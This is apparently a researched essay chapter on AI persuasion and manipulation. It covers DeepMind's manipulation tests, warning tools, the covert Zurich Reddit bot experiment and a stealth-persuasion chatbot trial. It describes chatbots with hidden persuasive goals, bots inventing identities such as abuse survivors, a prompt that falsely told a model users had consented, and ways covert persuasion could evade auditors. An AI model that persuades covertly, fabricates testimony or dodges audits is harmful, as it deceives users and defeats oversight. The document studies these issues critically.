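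The evidence on warnings is mixed. One hopeful interpretation is that people who know an AI is trying to persuade them examine its arguments more closely and reject only the bad ones. Knowing the AI's aim halved its influence on policy questions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but made no clear difference to how persuasive its rebuttals of conspiracy theories were in *Just the Facts*. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also argued back more and wrote slightly more messages, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention.

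But the people who read the stronger partisan warning also argued more, and a truthful correction persuaded them less. The comparison with *Just the Facts* is weak too. Only 132 people in that experiment knew the AI's aim beforehand, so the experiment could easily have missed a 28% loss. Orchinik and Rand's results also give little sign that warnings improved people's judgement. Their first experiment used factual arguments with some participants and emotional appeals with others. If a warning made people better judges of evidence, it should have weakened the emotional appeals more, but the warnings' effect didn't vary significantly across 32 combinations of warning, topic and approach.

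In Costello and colleagues' four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so a warning that lowers trust will probably keep people from accepting some true claims as well as false ones. This is a reason to prefer Orchinik and Rand's general warning to a claim that the AI favours one party, though they didn't test their warning on an AI that was correcting a falsehood. A better experiment would show people the same warning before an honest argument and before a dishonest one.

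## Google DeepMind's test for manipulative tactics

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and tried to count the manipulative tactics in what the model wrote. The experiments on voters measured how much an AI persuaded people, and some checked its claims, but they didn't count manipulative tactics. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind uses manipulation tests like this one on its own models and has released the materials so that others can run them.

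### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

The test builds on a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which distinguishes two ways influence can harm someone. Process harm occurs when the influence subverts a person's reasoning, whatever she then does. Outcome harm occurs when it leads her to believe or do something bad for her. If a chatbot uses exaggerated talk of eviction to frighten Ana into supporting the rent cap, it does her process harm even if she would have voted for the cap anyway. Honest persuasion can also end badly, for example if someone follows good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

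The 2024 paper recommends focusing on process harm, partly because it is hard to define bad outcomes that apply to everyone. Counting calories, for example, can help many people but endanger someone who is already underweight. Bad outcomes are even harder to define in politics, since no tester can say which vote on a rent cap would be bad for Ana.

DeepMind measures process harm by the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. It measures outcome harm by how many people changed their beliefs, or acted, in the direction the model promoted. Both measures are rough proxies for harm. The cue count records what the model wrote but can't show whether the text subverted anyone's reasoning, since a voter may ignore a guilt trip. The outcome measure counts every move towards the model's side, including moves that good arguments caused or that left the person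 better off, so the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy".

### The eight cues

The researchers chose the cues from the 2024 taxonomy with the help of outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. In the rent-cap campaign, they might look like this:

| Cue | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Tell Ana that without the cap she will be homeless by winter, when nothing suggests it |
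| Appeal to guilt | Tell her that if she stays at home, her neighbours' evictions will be her fault |
| Othering and maligning | Describe landlords as a greedy class who alone caused the housing shortage |
| Doubt in her environment | Suggest that she can't believe anything local newspapers print about rents |
| Doubt in her perception | Insist that she misremembers how much her rent has gone up |
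| False promises | Guarantee that her rent will fall the month after the vote |
| Social conformity pressure | Warn that her friends will think less of her if she votes no |
| False urgency or scarcity | Press her to commit tonight, though the vote is weeks away |

Nearly all of these belong to one category of the taxonomy, "manipulative strategies". The other five are building trust, seeming human, personalisation, deception, and changing how a choice is presented, which includes cherry-picking. So a chatbot could invent an eviction statistic, or tell Ana only the facts favouring the cap, without showing any of the cues the test counts. Inventing facts and selecting them one-sidedly were the chatbots' main faults in the earlier political experiments.

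The count also leaves out concealment. According to the paper, rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, but the model always hid its goal in this test. By that definition, a reply with no cues could still be part of a manipulative conversation.

### How the test works

The researchers ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning:

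- One group talked for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues.
- Another talked with a model that had the hidden goal but no instruction to use cues. The researchers also told this model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The control group turned over cards that all favoured one side.

American participants considered policies on federal funding for public broadcasters, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. Indian participants considered policies on farm subsidies, a national minimum wage or the status of gig workers. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and give part of a small bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups, and they forbade participants to leave the browser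 window so that nobody would discover this. The rule also kept participants from checking anything the model told them.

In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one and could then stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects.

### Results on public policy

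When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt. The lower figure is in some ways more worrying, because an operator can easily give a model a one-sided goal without thinking about tactics.

The counts published with the study give these shares of participants:

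| Outcome | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other side of the issue | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Became much surer of their side | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first row covers people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. The second covers everyone else and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Both versions of the model beat the cards on the first three outcomes. The difference in donations was not statistically significant.

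The petition result depends partly on the others. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion and counted a signature only if it also matched the model's goal. Because more people ended up on the model's side, signatures would increase even if the model made no one more willing to sign.

In the policy studies, the chatbot argued for one side throughout, but few participants seem to have realised this. When asked whether it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", they gave the model with only a hidden goal an average of 3.70 out of 5, and the model told to manipulate 3.50. On the hidden-influence account, these ratings are probably better evidence of manipulation than the cue count.

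### Finance, health and the three countries

The model had its largest effect in finance. Among people who had preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking with the model told to manipulate, 62% after talking with the one that had only a hidden goal, and 35% after reading cards. In health, 55% switched after talking with the model told to manipulate, 41% after talking with the one that had only a hidden goal, and 46% after reading cards, so the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. People who already leaned toward the option it promoted were significantly less likely to become surer after talking with it than after reading the cards. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it duller.

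King reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true relative to the cards. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. The model told to manipulate changed the minds of a larger share of its opponents in health than in public policy.

Responses differed between countries, and India's differed most. On public policy, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become much surer of their view but more likely to sign and to donate. Americans became surer, and donated, more often than Britons. The researchers sensibly conclude that results from one place may not hold in another, but these comparisons do little to support that. They combine people who talked with the model and people who read cards, so they show how readily each sample changes its mind or signs things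 in general. The samples also considered mostly different policies.

### Cues and influence

On public policy, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled its rate of manipulative cues but made no clear difference to what people believed or did. Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is the study's best evidence that more cues don't always bring more influence. Cues may still have some effect, since the gap of about three percentage points in how many people switched sides is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about nine points. In health, and on one of the finance measures, the model told to manipulate had significantly more effect, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

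The researchers also looked at which cues appeared in the conversations that changed people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence, while othering and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not assign the cues at random. A model may use appeals to fear mostly on people who are already resisting its arguments, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little. The researchers also did not correct for testing many combinations.

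A separate study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with different methods. In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. When four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion were applied to the conversations, their scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others consistently underestimated it.

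Many safety tests examine only a model's output, since recruiting thousands of people is slow and expensive. On this evidence, such tests can't measure a model's influence. A developer could train every manipulative cue out of a model and leave its influence almost intact, because the model could still persuade people with a long list of claims. That would still be an improvement if the claims were true and people had time to consider them. Tests of political output therefore need to check facts and omissions as well as tone.

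Another problem is that the results change when the users are simulated. When DeepMind had another language model play the participant, 64.5% of replies contained manipulative cues with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% did without them, more than double the rates with real people. In simulated conversations where the model was only supposed to help the user decide, the share was 1.9%.

### Who decides what counts as a cue

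A language model acted as the judge, counting manipulative tactics using written definitions and examples. It was right 95% of the time on clear cases that outside experts had labelled. The researchers then collected harder cases, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge was right only 57% of the time on these.

Experts and laypeople didn't agree with each other either. In a small sample of the harder cases, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's standard for manipulation is more stable than ordinary people's. But 0.15 is very low, and a cue that experts and laypeople can't both recognise is weak evidence that a model manipulated someone. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8%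 is more trustworthy than either figure alone, since the same judge produced both.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the tenants' group and the landlords will differ on whether an eviction warning exaggerates the danger. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* acknowledges that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because people mix the two. Its example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames a client about their body.

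### One-sided cards and small stakes

The cards are a fair baseline for measuring what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material, which voters already do plenty of. But the control group also faced manipulation, because the researchers told people in the policy studies that the cards summarised top search results when they had selected every card to favour one side. The cards also changed minds, so the comparison understates the model's full effect.

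The baseline can't show how much of the model's influence came from manipulation. Measuring that would have required a third chatbot that openly argued for the same position with accurate facts and no cues. If that chatbot had influenced people just as much, the cues and the hidden goal would have added nothing.

Research ethics also limits the test. Researchers can't have an AI try to talk participants into ruining their health or finances, so they used made-up supplements and a few dollars, and explained everything afterwards. They treat small shifts under these conditions as a warning of larger ones. This may overstate the danger, because people probably give up part of an unexpected bonus more easily than their savings, or a party they have supported for years. It may also understate the danger, since a single conversation can't show what months of daily use would do. King describes the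 materials as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but also notes that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs.

### Tools that point out tactics to users

If software can recognise manipulative tactics, it could warn people about them during a conversation. The largest effect of such warnings so far comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. About half used an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot might be manipulative. It then tagged suspect replies, and users could click to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. On a 100-point scale, people with this interface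 moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for people without it.

This shows what accurate warnings might do, but no one can yet provide them for an ordinary chatbot. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The chatbot was also manipulative in every conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether the labels would put people off honest advice.

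Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that works independently of the chatbot. A separate model reads the conversation, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barks when the model detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other tactics. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics at set points. Participants without the dog followed 71.7% of the chatbot's slanted suggestions, compared with 53.7% for those who got warnings they could dismiss. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a reply to each warning helped significantly, but with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

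Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never correctly flagged one. The dismissible warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting tactics. In the other experiment, even when people could see the tags, they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and carried on with the conversation in about 40%.

Neither tool has been tried on political conversations, where a label such as "fearmongering" would be a political judgement. The tool's maker would be deciding which of the tenants' and landlords' arguments carried a warning. Telling people the chatbot's goal, without labelling its tactics, avoids most of this difficulty, and it halved the persuasive effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. About a fifth of the people who saw that disclosure didn't remember it afterwards, so a clearer one might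 reduce the effect further. But the operator has to be willing, or obliged, to reveal the goal.

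## Hidden persuasion on Reddit and in an everyday chatbot

An operator can disguise AI persuasion by hiding the speaker's identity or purpose. Most experiments can't show how well this works, because they pay people to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Two field experiments came closer to ordinary life. In one, people on a Reddit forum had invited strangers to change their minds and didn't know that some of the strangers were AI. In the other, an eight-week chatbot trial, people knew they were talking with an AI but didn't know it had been instructed to argue against their view on one policy.

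### Bots on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. They described the results in a short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

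Software first set aside posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models lacked. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- A generic reply, which the models wrote from the post alone.
- A personalised reply, for which the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
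- A "community aligned" reply, from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said they read every reply first to make sure it was harmless.

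The generic replies earned deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The draft therefore describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

### Invented lives

Many of the bots invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave his age at the time, and another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators also found bots posing as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

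In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments, which the moderators had released. The bots adopted an identity in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. About 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, but only 4% claimed formal credentials. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked just 100 of its decisions about identity, so the exact shares are uncertain. They also report that people on the forum make such appeals to authority much less often, though this comparison relies on earlier studies of human comments and not on replies in the same discussions.

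One reply in the draft argues that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would cause resentment. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a story about being abused at 15 is testimony, which is evidence only if the abuse happened. An AI has no childhood, so every such story was false. Readers had no way to check, and most people would think it cruel to ask a rape survivor for proof.

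The posters knew that the replies were meant to change their minds, since that is the purpose of the forum. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the replies were manipulative because the posters couldn't take into account who was writing them. They assumed, as people ordinarily do, that someone describing their own life was a real person.

### Why the success rate proves little

The researchers randomised which kind of AI reply a post received, but not whether it received an AI reply or a human one, so the headline comparison between AI and humans is not an experimental result. Anyone can post a quick comment on Reddit, whereas each AI reply was chosen over fifteen alternatives. The draft paper partly addresses this by comparing the AI with individual users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than 98% of them. That result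 is more impressive, but those users may have been answering different kinds of posts.

A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots had commented on by the time of the draft. People may be more likely to delete a post if the discussion went badly, in which case the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%. That is less than half the rate of the two better versions in the draft. It is still well above the human figure of 3%, though that figure may not count deleted posts in the same way.

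A delta also doesn't measure opinion, because people award one for a reply that makes them reconsider any part of their view, and they may do so partly out of politeness. Nobody asked them a month later what they thought. Some critics on the forum questioned whether all the posters were human.

The experiment also can't show whether the lies helped, because the researchers didn't compare replies with and without invented identities, or tell some posters that an AI had written the reply. If the replies earned deltas because of the made-up stories, the results show that lying about oneself is persuasive, which was already known.

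The comparison between the kinds of AI reply is more trustworthy because they were assigned at random. Using a profile of the poster added about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero and fits the weak results for personalisation in larger experiments. The model trained to imitate successful comments did worst. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no gain from training models to imitate persuasive conversations.

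Linch takes the Zurich result more seriously because real attempts to mislead people with AI will also be unethical. OpenAI had paid contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and they rated it better than about 78% of the human arguments. On the live forum, the AI reached the 98th percentile. Linch is right that an experiment that follows ethical rules may understate how persuasive AI could be when used by someone willing to lie. But the first percentile is based on contractors' ratings and the second on deltas from posters, and a realistic setting doesn't fix the problems with the comparison to humans.

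The draft also says that no user suggested that AI had written the comments. But in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. Only 13 of the 34 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list.

### The case against the experiment

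The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote in *META* that they would have refused permission if asked. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators described the forum as "a decidedly human space". They complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication. They said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

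The university first responded by giving the lead researcher a formal warning and promising stricter reviews, but it said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later emerged that the ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and said they had stopped using the data.

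The researchers' instructions for guessing users' age, race and politics told the AI that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it needn't worry about ethics, though none of them had. This makes the lack of consent look especially bad, because the researchers evidently foresaw that the model might object.

The researchers argued that the posters had asked for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst accepts that some research can go ahead without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she lists the conditions she would have checked. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the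 knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the study. Researchers should also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. To study a community, they need permission from whoever is responsible for it, in this case the moderators.

The experiment fails at least two of these tests. Nobody asked the moderators, and Hurst thinks a bot posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. She adds, fairly, that an ethics committee might not have foreseen this. But the researchers said they read each comment before posting it, so they would have seen the bot's claim to be a therapist.

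The claim that there was no other way is partly true. Hackenburg and colleagues had people agree to a study and then talk with a partner who might be human or AI, so consent doesn't require revealing which. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. Neither method shows how people respond when they don't know they are in a study, which may be worth learning, but learning it wouldn't have required inventing a rape survivor. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen and rejected the idea that it was low-risk.

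### A chatbot with a side

The second experiment did get consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla told participants beforehand that they might come across persuasive information, but not what about. They built a general-purpose chatbot that resembled the well-known ones, with web search and a voice mode, and ran it on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

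| Group | People | The chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view on universal basic income when the topic fitted | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | A different chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income |

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have some interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. All this should have made stealth persuasion easier.

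The system prompt limited the chatbot to one mention of UBI per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it was relevant. The chatbot would argue for UBI to people who opposed it and against it to people who supported it.

The team had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. So the researchers changed the chatbot for all three groups. In September they put an economic news story at the top of each user's daily digest, and a week later they added suggestions for conversations about economic topics to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered UBI. Reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

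Opinions in the stealth group ended up 0.034 standard deviations further in the direction the chatbot had argued (confidence interval 0 to 0.069). One open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. Stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by one percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect grew over time.

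### Receiving a message and accepting it

A persuader has to get a message to people, and the people then have to accept it. Experiments that pay participants to discuss a topic guarantee the first step. To see how much of the gap this explains, Velez and colleagues adjusted for exposure. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole average effect came from those people, the effect on them was

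0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations.

The paper gives 0.068, which it calculated from unrounded figures.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the mentions that were too hedged to count as arguing also moved people, or if the instruction slanted the chatbot's other answers about the economy, the true effect of a persuasive conversation was smaller than 0.067. The calculation also assumes that everyone who would have heard the argument without the instruction still heard it with the instruction. This is safe, because fewer than 1% of people in the other groups heard the argument by chance.

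If low exposure were the only problem, an effect of 0.36 on 51% of people would have produced an average effect of about 0.18. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. So low exposure roughly halved the effect, and most of the remaining gap arose because people who did receive the message hardly changed their minds.

They may have hardly changed because the chatbot said so little about UBI. In a typical stealth conversation that raised UBI, it spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make a difference. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

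Timing also affects the comparison, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a stealth mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the stealth effect after adjusting for exposure was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's. This group wasn't randomly chosen, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect on British participants, about 0.14 would have remained, which is about four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth rather than ten times.

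### When users raise the subject themselves

A smaller test earlier in the summer gives more reason for concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved people 0.17 standard deviations further towards its position than the balanced version did. The difference was about 0.10 after three weeks and almost zero after nine. The team didn't preregister this test, and it covered only one topic.

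Even so, it suggests that hiding an aim doesn't by itself make persuasion fail. The chatbot never revealed its lean, yet it had about five times the effect of the stealth mentions of UBI, presumably because people spent a whole conversation on the subject. It also had instructions to search for favourable sources and ignore contrary ones. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure gives it the same opportunity to persuade without revealing its lean.

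How often voters have such conversations matters as much as how persuasive the chatbot is. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved support by 21 points, support across the whole electorate would shift by about a fifth of a point. Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot measure the effect of a conversation but not how often people would have one unpaid, so they are good for comparing chatbots, models and tactics but poor for predicting elections. The eight-week trial was also less natural than it sounds, since it paid people $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations.

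### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale (0.11 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried hidden persuasion might drive customers away.

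That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to use it, which probably hid any wish to stop. A shift of 0.14 points also means most people noticed little or nothing. It is easy to leave a chatbot built for a study, but someone whose notes, files and habits are tied to a commercial one might tolerate a lot of bias.

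People noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation, which they rated 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them.

### Grok's altered instructions

An extreme example came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, spent several hours bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI promised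 extra checks.

The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February, and that Grok's system prompts had since appeared on GitHub, where anyone could read them. In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

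The May incident confirms that a single edit can change overnight what a widely used chatbot says about politics, and that a company's own controls may not stop it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone's views changed. Users noticed the edit to Grok because its effects were very clumsy. A prompt like the one for UBI, which tells the chatbot to wait for a suitable moment and then add two sentences, would not have made the news, so we can't infer from known incidents how common subtle manipulation is.

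### Can outside audits catch it?

Velez and colleagues argue that auditors can detect covert persuasion by a chatbot, because it has to show up in what the chatbot says. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers become more political.

This would probably have caught their own instruction. In conversations that gave the chatbot an opening, it mentioned UBI about 11% of the time. An auditor who asked a hundred questions about jobs and taxes could expect around eleven mentions, whereas the ordinary version hardly ever argued for or against UBI. Even an auditor who didn't suspect UBI beforehand could notice that one policy was coming up much more than it used to.

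Other designs would be harder to detect. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so supporters and opponents of UBI heard opposite arguments. An auditor who averaged the answers across many accounts might find no lean. A company with a policy to promote would more likely push everyone the same way, which is easier to detect. But a campaign that wanted to discourage one party's supporters from voting would tailor its messages, and an auditor would have to pose as different kinds of voters to detect it.

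Selective answers are also hard to detect. The chatbot that praised social media could cite real studies, and an auditor would have to know which ones it had left out. Asking the chatbot about its instructions doesn't help much, since DeepSeek kept them confidential in the researchers' tests. Publishing system prompts, as xAI did, is useful, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and they can't detect slant from post-training by reading it. An operator could also switch the persuasion off for accounts that behave like auditors.

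Jaidka and Ahmed want independent audits too, because they think disclosure rules won't be enough. On a forum, though, auditors would first have to find the bots. Reddit could use its own systems for detecting fake accounts, but outside researchers don't have them.

The small effect of stealth persuasion is therefore only limited reassurance. The experiment tested one policy with a deliberately restrained system prompt. The researchers did not post-train the models to be more persuasive, which added a few points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have put them on guard. Other features probably exaggerated the effect. Opinions on UBI are easier to change than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate, and the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot openings that ordinary use wouldn't. The experiment makes it unlikely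 that a chatbot could quietly change many votes with passing remarks, but it doesn't rule out larger effects from a chatbot that people consult about politics.

### Does hidden influence that barely works still wrong people?

An effect of one percentage point could decide a close election. But suppose a company did what the researchers did, without asking anyone, and it had no effect. On Tarsney's account, the users would have little to complain about, since their choices wouldn't have changed. Susser and colleagues could still call it a manipulative practice. It is most clearly manipulative on Klenk's account, because a chatbot that argues for UBI to people who oppose it and against UBI to people who support it can't be choosing its side by which has the better reasons.

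A financial adviser who takes secret payments to recommend a fund wrongs his client even if she ignores the recommendation and loses no money, because she relied on him to work for her and he was also working for somebody else. A person who asks a chatbot for help with her household budget is in much the same position if it has hidden instructions to promote a policy to her.

The more a chatbot presents itself as the user's own assistant, the more serious it is for it to secretly serve someone else. Few people feel wronged by paid product placement they didn't notice in a film, but a film doesn't offer to advise anyone. The size of the effect still matters, both for how serious the wrong is and for how much effort governments should put into preventing it. A hidden remark that changes nobody's mind is a small wrong, even if a company does it to millions of people.

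Participants in the chatbot trial had agreed to the possibility of persuasion, so they have much less cause for complaint than the Reddit users, who hadn't agreed to anything. Hurst sees taking part in research as a service, so researchers owe people information about it even when the risks are low. That duty doesn't depend on whether a poster awarded a delta. Someone who replied to the invented rape survivor with sympathy, or with a true story of her own, was deceived even if her opinions didn't change.

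Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they stop believing strangers' accounts of their own lives, real survivors and shelter workers will find it harder to change anyone's mind.

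## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the November 2026 midterms, campaigns used chatbots to text voters and tried to influence the answers ChatGPT and its competitors gave about candidates. Voters asked those assistants when to vote and sometimes whom to vote for. Because no researcher paid voters to take part, the election is better evidence than most studies of how many people AI reaches. It is much weaker evidence of whether AI changed their minds, because there was no control group.

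### Text messages from a candidate's chatbot

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to stop companies from building data centres without local support. He still used chatbots to text voters, hoping to make people feel listened to. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns load these chatbots with approved material, and each can hold thousands of conversations a day. The chatbots record what voters care about, and some also try to persuade them.

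A person usually writes the first message, and AI takes over when the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Some companies train the AI to sound like the candidate. Voters could easily think they were still texting a person, and North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose the use of AI in the first message. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, told NPR that campaigns should always disclose this, but that doing so "defeats the purpose". In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label made no difference to a chatbot's persuasive effect, so he may be too pessimistic. But the experiment paid people to stay, and a label might stop voters from replying at all.

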